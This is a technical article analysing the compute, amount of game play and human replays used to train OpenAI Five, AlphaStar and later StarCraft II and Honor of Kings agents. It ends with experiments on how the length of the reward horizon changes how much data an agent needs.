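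This robustness took a lot of compute. Each of the twelve agents had the same amount of hardware, so three-quarters of the total went to training the nine exploiters, which DeepMind never entered on Battle.net.

### What OpenAI Five's training consumed

To train OpenAI Five, ordinary processors ran the games, one pool of graphics processors (GPUs) computed the heroes' actions, and another pool updated the network. Each update used a batch of 1 to 3 million timesteps from many games. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 samples of 16 timesteps, for a batch of 2,949,120 timesteps.

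| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Timesteps per batch | 983,040 to 3,145,728 | 983,040 |
| GPUs updating the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| Processor cores running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Compute for updates, in PFLOP/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the match against OG | 150 ± 5 |

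A PFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, so 770 of them make about 6.7 × 10²² operations. Berner and colleagues calculated the 770 figure by multiplying the number of updates by the number of GPUs and the operations each GPU performed per update. Training continued for nine days after the match and brought the total to 820 ± 50 PFLOP/s-days. The run lasted almost ten months but included only 180 days of training, because the team often had to restart it or go back to an earlier version.

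These totals leave out most of what OpenAI paid for. The GPUs that updated the network accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on the GPUs that chose actions, 30% on the processors that ran the games, and 10% on testing and other overhead. These percentages are shares of spending, and a dollar buys very different amounts of arithmetic on different machines, so dividing 770 by 0.3 would not give the project's total compute. The totals also exclude preliminary experiments and everything the team trained before the last fresh start, in June 2018.

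OpenAI (2019) put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota 2, or 250 years for each day of training. In a 2018 post, OpenAI reported 180 years a day for an earlier run, or about 900 if each of the five heroes is counted separately. The 45,000 years appear to count a team's play once. By 5 April 2019, OpenAI Five had completed about 220,000 iterations, which amounts to between 29,000 and 94,000 years of one team's play, depending on the batch size. If OpenAI had counted heroes separately, 45,000 years would be only 9,000 years of team play, well below that range.

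OpenAI Five had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 by the time it lost at The International in August 2018. From then until the match against OG, its experience grew 4.5-fold but its training compute grew eightfold. The network more than tripled in size soon after the defeats, so learning from each additional year of play took more compute.

### Changing the agent without starting again

Dota 2's publisher, Valve, released new versions of the game during training, and Berner and colleagues regularly changed what the agent could observe and do. They used techniques they called surgery to transfer the trained network to each new design without losing its skill, so they didn't have to train a new network from random weights after each change. They performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months.

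Suppose that part of the network combines two observations as

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂

and the team wants to add a third observation, x₃, such as the time until Roshan reappears. They add it with a weight of zero:

y = 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0x₃

The weight on a new observation started at zero, so the agent at first played exactly as before. If the observation proved useful, training moved the weight away from zero. The team similarly added units inside the network with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so they initially had no effect on the rest of the network.

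This didn't work for the agent's memory, the LSTM, which feeds its output back into itself. When the team doubled its size in August 2018, zero weights would have left the new units identical throughout training. Large random weights would have disrupted the agent's play, so the team kept them small, using the largest that didn't noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill. The change increased the network from about 44 million to 157 million parameters.

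Each surgery also had to convert the saved versions that served as opponents. If the conversion made them play worse, the agent would face weaker opponents from then on. After a surgery, the system played for several hours without changing the network, so that the statistics it used to scale updates could settle.

These techniques let OpenAI move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG. But Berner and colleagues found that the agent's skill eventually leveled off below that of an agent trained from scratch in the final environment.

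### The cost of learning and the cost of changing the system

After beating OG, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights. This took about two months and 150 ± 5 PFLOP/s-days, roughly a fifth of the compute OpenAI Five had used. The paper's main text gives 12 June as the end date, but its account of compute usage gives 12 July, which fits the two months. The team stopped training once Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, because they only wanted to check that their final design could reproduce the earlier agent's performance. They believe Rerun would have kept improving.

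Rerun's compute is an estimate of how much was needed to learn the game once the team knew how to set up the training. OpenAI Five used another 620 PFLOP/s-days, mostly because the team was developing the system while training it. The agent spent much of its run adapting to new items, observations and rules, under settings that the team was still adjusting by trial and error.

The team could not have avoided the extra 620 PFLOP/s-days by running Rerun first, because Rerun depended on what they had learned from the longer run. Surgery probably used less compute than restarting would have. Berner and colleagues calculate that twenty two-month restarts, at 150 PFLOP/s-days each, would have taken 40 months and 3,000 PFLOP/s-days. They call this comparison naive, since a team that had to restart each time would probably have made fewer changes.

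Rerun's total is the better guide to how much experience a long game requires. OpenAI Five's total is closer to what a project on an unfamiliar task might require, though it still leaves out the other machines and the early experiments.

### How much play Rerun needed

Berner and colleagues do not report Rerun's total experience, but their figures allow an estimate. They examined versions of Rerun up to number 56,000, so it completed at least that many iterations. Each had 32 updates, and each update used 983,040 timesteps:

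56,000 × 32 × 983,040 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹² timesteps

At 0.133 seconds per timestep, this comes to about 7,400 years of play by one team, or about 88 million full-length games of 20,000 timesteps. The network had about 159 million parameters, so there were roughly 11,000 timesteps, or 25 minutes of play, per parameter.

A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate 3.3 years of play. Rerun had over 2,000 times as much.

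The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- It treats every timestep as new. Rerun used its data between 1.0 and 1.1 times on average, so the true amount of play may be up to 10% lower.
- It assumes that training stopped at 56,000 iterations. If Rerun had kept up its pace until 12 July, it would have reached about 70,000, and all the figures would be a quarter higher.
- It counts a team's play once. Counting the five heroes separately gives 37,000 years, or about two hours per parameter.
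- The number of games assumes that each lasts 45 minutes and supplies data from one side. If both sides supplied data, the number of actual games would be half as large.

OpenAI's figure of 45,000 years of play for the longer run, OpenAI Five, supports the result. Rerun's 7,400 years are about 16% of that, close to the 19% of OpenAI Five's compute that Rerun used.

Much of this play went into the last part of Rerun's improvement. The table applies the same calculation to the points where the team recorded Rerun's TrueSkill.

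| Day | Iterations | TrueSkill | Years of play (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | 3,100 |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | 5,700 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | 7,200 |

Rerun needed about 2,000 years of play to get from random actions to a skill rating of 210, and another 5,200 years to gain the next 48 points, which put it slightly above the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. How much data Dota 2 requires therefore depends heavily on how well the agent has to play.

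The amount of play and compute needed also depends on the version of the game. Rerun learned only 17 of the 117 heroes. In small tests of early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by about 20%, which suggests that a fuller game might not have needed much more training. But when OpenAI trained a more skilled agent with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, it played the new ones about as well as someone in the 95th percentile of players and wasn't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

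### Old data, reused data and larger batches

The 7,400 years of play that Rerun used were not necessarily the minimum it needed. Berner and colleagues tested how the quality and quantity of data affected learning in smaller experiments, each using an eighth of Rerun's batch size and covering about the first week of training. They measured how many versions of the network an agent needed to reach a given TrueSkill and compared this with a standard run. Four standard runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so small differences between experiments may be due to chance.

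One experiment reduced the number of machines playing games, so the system had to reuse data more often. Reusing each sample two or three times could make training half as fast. With an eighth of the usual game machines, the system used each sample about six times, and the agent never reached a TrueSkill of 75.

Reusing samples therefore saved little or no play. An agent that uses each sample twice needs half as much new data for every version. If it also needs twice as many versions to reach the same skill, it needs as much play as before and twice as much training computation. If it used each sample three times and still needed twice as many versions, it would save a third of the play. Fewer machines also ran fewer games at once, so less varied data may account for some of the slowdown.

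Doubling the number of game machines helped slightly, even though it gave the system more data than it could use. The system picks samples at random, so some are repeated and others skipped even if it uses each one once on average. With independent draws, it would skip about 37% of the samples and use about 26% of them more than once, and extra data makes these repeats rarer.

Berner and colleagues also tested how the age of the data affected learning by delaying it before training. Data about eight versions old slowed learning significantly, even though eight versions took only a few minutes in a run lasting months. They designed the final system to keep data no more than about one version old.

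Sending segments of unfinished games helped to keep the data fresh, but it meant the agent learned from value estimates instead of game results. The team also tested a run in which the machines were synchronized, so that all data came from the latest version of the agent and was used only once. In that run, the agent learned about as much per version as in the standard run but took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150.

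Larger batches sped up training, though by less than the additional data would suggest. Rerun's batch was eight times as large as the standard one in these experiments. At a TrueSkill of 175, that made training about 2.5 times as fast, so the agent reached the same skill with

8 / 2.5 = 3.2

times as much play. OpenAI was paying in data to save time. Berner and colleagues estimate that with the smaller batch Rerun would have taken five months instead of two. If the ratio held throughout training, it would have needed about 2,300 years of play, or eight minutes per parameter.

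The real saving would probably have been smaller. Larger batches seemed to help more as agents became more skilled, and the team suspects that five months is too low. They also did not adjust the learning rate for each batch size. Still, the play-per-parameter figure partly reflects how quickly OpenAI wanted a result, and not only how hard Dota 2 was to learn.

### What AlphaStar's training consumed

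DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaStar with very different training budgets. The first beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018, and DeepMind announced it in January 2019. The second, described in the *Nature* paper, reached Grandmaster level on Battle.net later in 2019. Both ran on TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks.

| | January 2019 version | *Nature* version |
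|---|---|---|
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| TPUs per agent | 16 | 32 |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Several |
| Play per agent | Up to 200 years | Not reported |

The figure of 200 years, from DeepMind's January announcement, applies only to the earlier version. It may also exclude some of the training those agents built on. DeepMind later described it as an improvement that the *Nature* league started only from imitation agents, "rather than from previously trained agents from past experiments". New agents in the January league also branched off from existing ones, and DeepMind does not specify whether the 200 years include their predecessors' play.

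For the *Nature* version, Vinyals and colleagues report that each of the twelve agents had 16,000 matches running at once, on the equivalent of about 4,200 processor cores. Each agent also used 32 TPUs, half to choose actions and half to update the network. The whole league used 384 TPUs and about 50,000 cores.

Vinyals and colleagues don't convert AlphaStar's hardware use into a number of operations, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI Five's 770 PFLOP/s-days. OpenAI Five's figure also covers only the compute used for updating the model, whereas AlphaStar's TPUs chose actions too. Berner and colleagues mention AlphaStar as one of two projects that "matched or slightly exceeded our scale".

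The paper does support a rough estimate of play. The system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent and used its data twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new. An agent waited 370 milliseconds between steps on average. Over 44 days, this gives

25,000 × 3.8 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ steps

or about 1,100 years of play per agent. With 139 million parameters in the network, that is around four minutes per parameter. If the 50,000 steps were all new, both figures would double. Running 16,000 matches at normal speed for 44 days would produce about 1,900 years, so the estimate is at least plausible. It also assumes that the system kept up the same rate throughout, which the paper doesn't confirm.

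AlphaStar's figure of four minutes per parameter covers only an agent's own games, but the main agents became strong by playing opponents that also needed training. If we divide the play of all twelve agents among the three main ones, each accounts for about 4,500 years, or 17 minutes per parameter, which is closer to Rerun's 25.

AlphaStar had also learned from human games before its reinforcement learning began. At ten minutes each, the 971,000 replays add up to about 18 years of StarCraft II, or 37 if both players count. The agents DeepMind trained on these games rated above 84% of human players. The reinforcement learning that took them to Grandmaster used about 30 times as much play for each agent, not counting its opponents' training. This comparison somewhat favours imitation, because early improvements tend to take less play, as they did for Rerun.

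## Later agents trained on smaller budgets

AlphaStar used roughly 1,100 years of play for each agent, and OpenAI's Rerun used about 7,400 years. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI looked for the smallest amount of play that would work, but teams with fewer machines had to. In 2020, two of these teams built StarCraft II agents that beat Grandmaster players after far less play than AlphaStar used. A third team's agents beat professional teams at Honor of Kings, a Tencent game similar to Dota 2, after two weeks of training. Better methods explain part of the reduction. The StarCraft II agents' task was also easier, because each agent learned to play only one race and did its reinforcement learning on a single map.

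### How many human games imitation needs

Tencent's TStarBot-X plays only Zerg. Han, Xiong and colleagues (*TStarBot-X*, 2020) first trained it to imitate 309,571 replays of games between Zerg players, about a third of the number DeepMind had used. When the network learned from the replays as recorded, it won only 68% of its games against the elite bot.

Human players spend much of a game on routine commands, so a network trained to copy them gets few examples of rare but important decisions, such as which advanced building to construct. Han and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, which changes how much each kind of action counts in training. They gave waiting a fifth of its normal weight and gave a quarter to a general-purpose command that moves or attacks depending on its target. Actions that appeared less than once per replay got extra weight, up to ten times the normal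 amount. For example, each instance of an action that appeared in one replay out of five counted five times. This raised the win rate from 68% to 85%. Further training on 1,500 replays with at least one player rated above 6,200 raised it to 90%.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), at the Beijing company inspir.ai, used still fewer replays. In *SCC*, they trained a Terran agent called StarCraft Commander, or SCC, on 105,034 games. They also tried subsets of 15,579 and 4,638 games. At their best, the networks trained on each of the three collections won slightly more than 70% of games against the elite bot. The full collection became useful only when the team used larger batches for each update.

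The skill of the players made more difference. A network trained on 17,173 replays by players rated above 5,300 won about 85% of its games, about ten percentage points more than a network trained on a similar number of replays by players rated above 4,300. The final imitation agent was trained on the full collection and then on 3,458 games won by players rated above 5,500. It beat the elite bot more than 97% of the time.

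DeepMind's *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of games. Imitation agents trained on a tenth of the 1.4 million games had nearly the same win rate as agents trained on all of them. Training only on games by players rated above 6,000, about 2% of the data, reduced the win rate from 84% to 65%. As in SCC, the best approach was to train on everything first and then on the best games.

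AlphaStar's 971,000 replays were therefore probably more than it needed to play well against the scripted elite bot. It is less clear how many it needed to prepare for reaching Grandmaster, because the bot is too weak for results against it to separate good agents from excellent ones.

### How far recorded games take an agent

Mathieu and colleagues trained StarCraft II agents entirely on recorded human games. The agents could play new games to measure their strength but could not learn from them. This setting, called offline reinforcement learning, removes the need to generate new experience for training. The 1.4 million recorded games contain about 30 years of play, counting each game once.

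The simplest agent only imitated human players. Others also learned a value function that predicted, from each position, whether the player would win. One method then made recorded actions more likely if they led to better positions than expected. Another used the value function during play to search through possible actions and choose among them.

The table shows the results on an Elo scale where the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat is rated 1,000.

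| Agent | Rating | Wins against the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,380 | 88% |
| Imitation, then training on the best players' wins | 1,485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic, which reinforces better-than-expected actions | 1,548 | 98% |
| Imitation with a value function and search during play | 1,578 | 95% |
| Final AlphaStar | 2,968 | 100% |

The best offline agent won 90% of its games against a version of DeepMind's original imitation agent that played all three races. It was still rated 1,390 points below the final AlphaStar and, by the Elo formula, would be expected to win about one in 3,000 games against AlphaStar. The comparison is not exact, because AlphaStar used a separate network for each race and the offline agents used one for all three. But separate networks added only about 110 points to the original imitation agent, far less than the gap.

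Imitation falls short partly because it copies an average of many players, regardless of who won. Training on the game's result as well helps only somewhat because, as Mathieu and colleagues point out, the winner of a game between two weak players would usually lose to the loser of a professional game. A value function trained on such games predicted the winner correctly at only 72% of steps.

A more basic limitation is that an offline agent cannot test its predictions by playing. Suppose its value function wrongly predicts that an unusual attack will succeed. An agent that learns by playing will try the attack, lose and lower its estimate, but an offline agent's data may contain no game that corrects the mistake. When Mathieu and colleagues used search to try to improve an agent over several rounds, its play stopped getting better after the first. They suspect that the search favoured unfamiliar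 actions whose value the network had overestimated.

The length of the reward horizon does not explain the shortfall. The offline actor-critic agents used a discount factor of 0.99995 per 45-millisecond game step, which gives a reward horizon of 15 minutes. The average game lasted 11 minutes, so the final result still had about 47% of its full weight at the start of an average game. AlphaStar used several orders of magnitude more compute than the offline agents, which may explain some of its lead. But the standard imitation network had stopped improving by the end of its training, so training it longer on the same games would not have closed the gap.

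### Making a small league work

After imitation learning, Han and colleagues tried to follow AlphaStar's league by training one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Their system generated new experience at 1/73 of the speed of DeepMind's system and processed it at 1/30 of the speed, reusing each piece of data about five times.

The agents improved, but in several repetitions the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. AlphaStar's exploiters regularly restarted from the imitation agent and had enough training to become strong opponents again before the next restart. At Tencent's scale, the same amount of training would have taken more than ten days per round. With shorter rounds, the exploiters could not catch up with the main agent, which never restarted, so the main agent faced too few strong strategies.

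The imitation agent was also a poor agent to restart from. It sometimes lost to Platinum players, while AlphaStar's imitation agent had reached Diamond, one league higher. Han and colleagues suspect their smaller network and narrower selection of replays were responsible.

They made three changes to the league:

- Some exploiters began from imitation agents that had received extra training on particular units or strategies. Exploiters could also continue from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of games against the main agent, so they did not have to relearn everything.
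- Hand-written rules guided the main agent in a few situations. If it saw enemy aircraft, for instance, a rule encouraged it to construct a building that would let it produce anti-air units.
- For the first four minutes of each game, a penalty kept the main agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's penalty tied the agent to human play throughout training, which would have held back an agent whose imitation of humans was weak.

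In week-long comparisons, the more varied league produced stronger main agents than the copy of AlphaStar's league. The rules helped a little, and the new penalty helped much more. In the full 57-day run, the agents' ratings rose noticeably faster after the team introduced the penalty on day 42. Han and colleagues conclude that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's method "can not succeed" with so little compute, but their evidence shows only that it did badly in short runs for one race.

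The rules helped the agents with decisions that come up rarely. An agent might have to upgrade its main building once in thousands of actions to counter an enemy's aircraft many minutes later. Without the rules, the agents spent a large amount of training time discovering such simple requirements, which a person can learn by reading the instructions. The rules therefore reduced the amount of play by putting more human knowledge into the system.

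SCC shows that a small league could work without hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues also found that exploiters took longer and longer to train from the imitation agent as the main agent improved. The researchers started some new exploiters from the current main agent instead, and rewarded them for following a particular human plan as well as for winning. Exploiters rewarded only for winning struggled to learn an early raid that human players often use. With the extra reward, exploiters learned to carry out the raid well, and the main agents learned to stop it.

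Both teams kept AlphaStar's main reward for winning or losing, along with pseudo-rewards for following human plans. TStarBot-X, like AlphaStar, did not discount future rewards, which shows that an undiscounted reward at the end of the game could work on a smaller budget once the agent had learned from human games.

Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the league again to train ROA-Star, which they describe in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They gave exploiters specific goals, which made them better at finding weaknesses, and trained agents to model their opponents' behavior and respond to it during the game. They claim that ROA-Star is better than AlphaStar and was trained with "orders of magnitude less resources". Their resource comparison covers a single agent in the league, and their strength comparison covers only games between Protoss players. The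 paper therefore does not establish how many fewer resources a full AlphaStar league for all three races would need.

### Results against StarCraft II players

TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four people. Two were Master players who specialised in other races but played Zerg against it, and they lost all 24 games. The other two were Grandmasters, who won one of their 12 games between them. One Grandmaster praised how the agent ran its economy, while the player who beat it said it was poor at handling several tasks at once.

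SCC won 17 of 20 test games against players from Diamond to Grandmaster. It then beat two professional players, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each in June 2020. Both thought its unit control could still improve but were impressed by its long-term management of its economy. This is some evidence that SCC learned more than how to fight well on its smaller budget, although it comes from only four games.

Neither agent played under the conditions of AlphaStar's Battle.net test. TStarBot-X played without a camera limit, on one map and only against Zerg. SCC played people only in Terran-versus-Terran games on one map, with a setup similar to AlphaStar's January 2019 version. SCC also beat the built-in bots of all three races on three maps, including one it had never trained on, but those games don't show how well it would play against skilled Protoss and Zerg players.

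### A one-minute horizon in Honor of Kings

In Honor of Kings, two teams of five heroes gather gold, destroy towers and try to destroy each other's base, much as in Dota 2. Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for this game in 14 days, using 320 GPUs and 35,000 processors.

Like OpenAI Five, the agent learned through self-play with shaped rewards. These included 0.005 for a unit of gold, 1 for a kill, −1 for a death and 2.5 for destroying the enemy base. The value function made separate estimates for five groups of rewards, such as farming, fighting and winning. During training it also received information about the enemy that the agent could not see, as AlphaStar's did. Both the separate estimates and the extra information raised the agent's rating.

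The later agent's discount factor was 0.998. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes an earlier agent for the one-against-one version of the game, gives a half-life of about 46 seconds. A discount factor of 0.998 gives the same half-life with OpenAI Five's timestep of 0.133 seconds. If the later agent used that timestep too, its reward horizon was about 67 seconds, close to OpenAI Five's starting value.

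With these settings, the reward for winning affected the agent directly only near the end of the game. That reward was worth about 33 units of gold three minutes before a win, and less than a tenth of a unit ten minutes before. For most of the game, the agent had to rely on rewards for gold, kills and towers.

Even so, the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams between February and April 2020. Its average response time was 193 milliseconds, and it made about as many actions per minute as top players. Tencent then opened it for five days to players at about the game's highest rank. It won 97.7% of 642,047 matches and lost nearly 15,000, though many more people had a chance to look for weaknesses than in OpenAI Five's public test.

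A short horizon was therefore enough to beat professionals at this game, given frequent shaped rewards. Ye and colleagues did not compare it with longer horizons, which might have made the agent stronger still. OpenAI's experiment, in which longer horizons helped an already skilled Dota 2 agent, is better evidence on the effect of lengthening the horizon.

The order in which heroes were introduced greatly affected how much training the agent needed. OpenAI had struggled to expand beyond 17 heroes. Ye and colleagues trained on 40, which raises the number of possible team pairings from 4.9 million to about 214 billion. They first divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate teacher network for each group, always with the same two teams. They then trained a single network to reproduce the teachers' choices and value estimates, and finally trained that network further with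 random teams.

Staged training took 336 hours in total. An agent that trained with random teams from the beginning was still 400 Elo points below the target after 480 hours. With 20 heroes, the staged approach saved much less time, taking 144 hours instead of 192. Both methods used the same game and amount of hardware, so the time saved came from how the training was organised.

### Single computers and language models

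Other researchers reduced the budget much further but gave up top-level play. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) presents an agent for the full two-player game of StarCraft II that can train on one consumer computer with one GPU. The paper reports "non-trivial" performance against scripted bots on a single map and acknowledges that the agent is far behind the large systems.

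*On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* applies hierarchical learning, an older idea. Its agent chooses among sequences of actions extracted from expert games, which makes the set of choices about ten times smaller. Here too, human games provide some of what the agent would otherwise have to discover. The agent trains against progressively harder opponents.

More recent work uses language models in StarCraft II. *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, is about using them to adjust an agent's policy in real time. The amount of training data behind such a system is hard to compare with AlphaStar's, because the language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may include StarCraft II guides, and the agent whose policy it adjusts may have needed its own training.

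### How large the savings were

The table compares the main agents with their 2019 predecessors. The years of play for TStarBot-X are estimated from its data rate, assuming that its steps averaged 370 milliseconds, as AlphaStar's did. Strength is comparable between rows only if the agents played the same game under the same conditions.

| Agent | Human replays | New play | Machines and time | Reward | Strength and restrictions |
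|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, *Nature* version | 971,000 | About 1,100 years per agent (estimate) | 384 TPUs, 50,000 cores, 44 days | Win or loss, plus following human plans | Above 99.8% of ranked players; all races, several maps, camera limit |
| TStarBot-X | 309,571 | About 80 years for the main agent (estimate) | 144 GPUs, 13,440 cores, 57 days | Win or loss, plus following human plans | 35 of 36 games against Masters and Grandmasters; Zerg only, one map, no camera limit |
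| SCC | 105,034 | 30 years per agent | 1,000 games at once per agent, 58 days | Win or loss, plus following human plans | 4 of 4 games against professionals; Terran only, one map |
| Best *AlphaStar Unplugged* agent | 1.4 million | None | About 10¹⁰ training observations | Imitation, with search guided by predicted results | 1,390 points below AlphaStar; all races, ten maps |
| Rerun | None | About 7,400 years (estimate) | 1,024 GPUs, 51,200 cores, 8 weeks | Shaped | Over 98% of games against OpenAI Five; Dota 2 with 17 heroes |
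| Honor of Kings agent | None | Reported as machine time | 320 GPUs, 35,000 processors, 14 days | Shaped | 40 of 42 matches against professionals; 40 of the game's 101 heroes |

Wang and colleagues compare SCC's 30 years of play with the 200 years used by the January 2019 AlphaStar, which is almost seven times as much. The *Nature* version used an estimated 37 times or so as much as SCC, but it had to play under stricter conditions and against all three races.

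The later agents used less play partly because their networks were smaller. TStarBot-X had 20 million parameters and SCC had 49 million, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. TStarBot-X's main agent used about two minutes of play per parameter, about half of AlphaStar's four minutes. SCC used about 19 seconds per parameter, so its smaller network accounts for much less of the reduction.

TStarBot-X trained on far less play than AlphaStar but used about as much processor time as AlphaStar did per race. Its whole league generated about 240 years of play, roughly 19 times less than the 4,500 or so for each race in AlphaStar's league. Its processors ran for about 766,000 core-days, compared with about 740,000 per race for AlphaStar (2.2 million across three races). Processor time did not fall with the amount of play because TStarBot-X used two cores for each game, while AlphaStar ran about four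 games on each core.

The later budgets also leave out the work of discovering the basic approach. Wang and colleagues took their main ideas from the first AlphaStar, and Han and colleagues began with its published design. Their results show that expert play in one matchup did not require AlphaStar's full budget once people knew how to train such an agent. DeepMind may still have needed a larger budget than theirs to reach Grandmaster with all three races in 2019.

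## Experiments that measure how horizon length changes data needs

OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and their successors learned games lasting tens of minutes, but their results don't show how much less play a shorter game would have needed. Each agent learned one game of roughly one length, and agents with different horizons also had different rewards, networks, opponents and amounts of human data. OpenAI's trial without shaped rewards also lengthened the horizon, so it didn't isolate the effect of either change. A post titled *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* finds the same problem in studies of how performance grows with training, which usually use a game of fixed length or one like chess, where a longer game often means a stronger opponent. To measure how much extra data a long horizon requires, researchers need a task whose horizon they can change while keeping everything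 else the same.

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment to measure how horizon length changes the amount of data an agent needs. It was part of a wider study of how an agent's performance depends on its network size and how much experience it gets.

### Measuring skill by the compute it takes

Game scores are a poor measure for this purpose because equal gains in score can require very different amounts of learning. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It must learn to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but needs little further skill to average 15 or 20.

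Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least training compute with which a network of any size in the same family can reach the same average score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10¹⁴ operations, every agent that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁴, even if its own training used ten times as many.

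Measured this way, performance followed a regular pattern in all their environments, once they excluded the earliest part of training:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of network parameters, and E is the number of environment interactions (timesteps of experience). The other letters are positive constants that differ between environments. A larger network shrinks the first term and more experience shrinks the second, so when one term is much larger, that term limits how good the agent can get.

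The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget C between a bigger network and more experience. The best network size is proportional to C raised to the power

1 / (1 + α_N/α_E)

For Dota 2, the best network size grew as compute to the power of about 0.76. With ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large and trained on about 1.7 times as much experience.

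The team fitted these constants in three kinds of environment:

- Procgen, a collection of simple video games. They used StarPilot and two others, CoinRun and FruitBot, each at an easy and a hard setting, and trained for 200 million interactions.
- The one-against-one version of Dota 2, with LSTMs from 8 to 4,096 units wide and between 13.6 and 82.6 billion interactions.
- A toy task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

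### Changing the horizon without changing the task

In the toy task, the agent sees a random digit at each timestep and has to name it. It immediately receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, so the task requires no planning.

Hilton and colleagues made the horizon longer by changing how the learning algorithm assigned credit. They set λ to 1, so the algorithm credited each answer with the discounted rewards for all the answers after it, and they varied the discount factor:

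γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is 0 and each answer is credited only with its own reward. At h = 256, the longest horizon tested, γ is about 0.992 and each answer is also credited with rewards for hundreds of later digits that it could not have influenced. If the horizon is measured as it was for OpenAI Five, by adding up the reward weights, it is (h + 1)/2, or about 128 timesteps. That would be 17 seconds of Dota 2, while OpenAI Five's final horizon was 14 minutes.

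They then counted how many interactions each network needed to name 99% of the digits correctly. The number closely followed a straight line in h that started well above zero, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon slightly reduced the number, which the team suspected was due to poorly tuned settings.

A longer horizon could only increase the data needed to learn the digit task, because the later rewards held no information about the answer. In Dota 2, a longer horizon also lets the agent learn from consequences it would otherwise ignore. The digit task therefore measures the extra data a longer horizon requires, but not this benefit.

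### Why the cost follows a straight line

Hilton and colleagues had predicted this result from the noise in the learning signal. Suppose the agent correctly names a 7. Its credit for that answer is the reward of 1 plus the discounted rewards for all the digits that follow. The value function soon learns the average of those later rewards, and subtracting it leaves only random variation. If the variance of a single reward is 1, the variance of this leftover noise is

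γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = (h + 1/h − 2) / 4

The noise is zero at h = 1, about 3.5 at h = 16 and 63.5 at h = 256. Doubling h roughly doubles the noise, except at the shortest horizons.

The total variance of each update therefore has a part that comes from the task itself and a part that grows with h. Averaging over c times as many samples divides the variance by c, so an agent with c times the variance can make up for it with c times the data. The number of interactions needed to reach a given level is then approximately

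a + b × h

where a is the cost of learning the task with immediate credit, and b is the extra cost for each unit of horizon. Both depend on the network and on the level of skill required.

With invented figures of 2 million interactions for a and 20,000 for b, the cost grows as follows.

| Horizon h | Fixed cost | Cost of the horizon | Total interactions | Compared with h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
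| 1 | 2 million | 0.02 million | 2.02 million | 1 |
| 10 | 2 million | 0.2 million | 2.2 million | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2 million | 2 million | 4 million | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2 million | 20 million | 22 million | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2 million | 200 million | 202 million | 100 |

Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only doubles the total data required. Beyond 1,000, the fixed part hardly matters, and a tenfold longer horizon requires almost ten times as much data. If the data requirement were proportional to the horizon, the last row would be 10,000 times the first.

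### Coefficient and exponent

The longer horizon mostly changed the coefficient in the relation between compute and the best network size, and left the exponent much the same. A change in the coefficient multiplies the required compute by about the same factor for small and large networks. According to the fitted equations, the compute budget at which 500,000 parameters is the best network size was about four times as large at h = 256 as at h = 1.

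A change in the exponent would matter far more for large networks. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.71 at h = 64 and 0.66 at h = 256. A network a thousand times larger needs about 5,600 times the compute at an exponent of 0.80, and nearly 38,000 times at 0.66. Hilton and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a measurement problem. At long horizons, the larger networks had not trained long enough to show how well they could perform for the compute they used, so the exponents there are probably too low. The researchers also used one training run to represent many compute budgets, which can distort exponents, and they warn against relying on the precise values. Their finding that the exponent stays the same is therefore an interpretation of imperfect data, supported by the variance argument.

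### What the Dota 2 runs add

The same formula fitted one-against-one Dota 2, a game with delayed consequences and an opponent. The team did not vary the game's horizon but compared its results with those from the digit task. The exponents were similar, at 0.76 for Dota 2 and 0.80 for digits with h = 1, but the coefficients were very different. A network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 than on the digit task to use compute efficiently.

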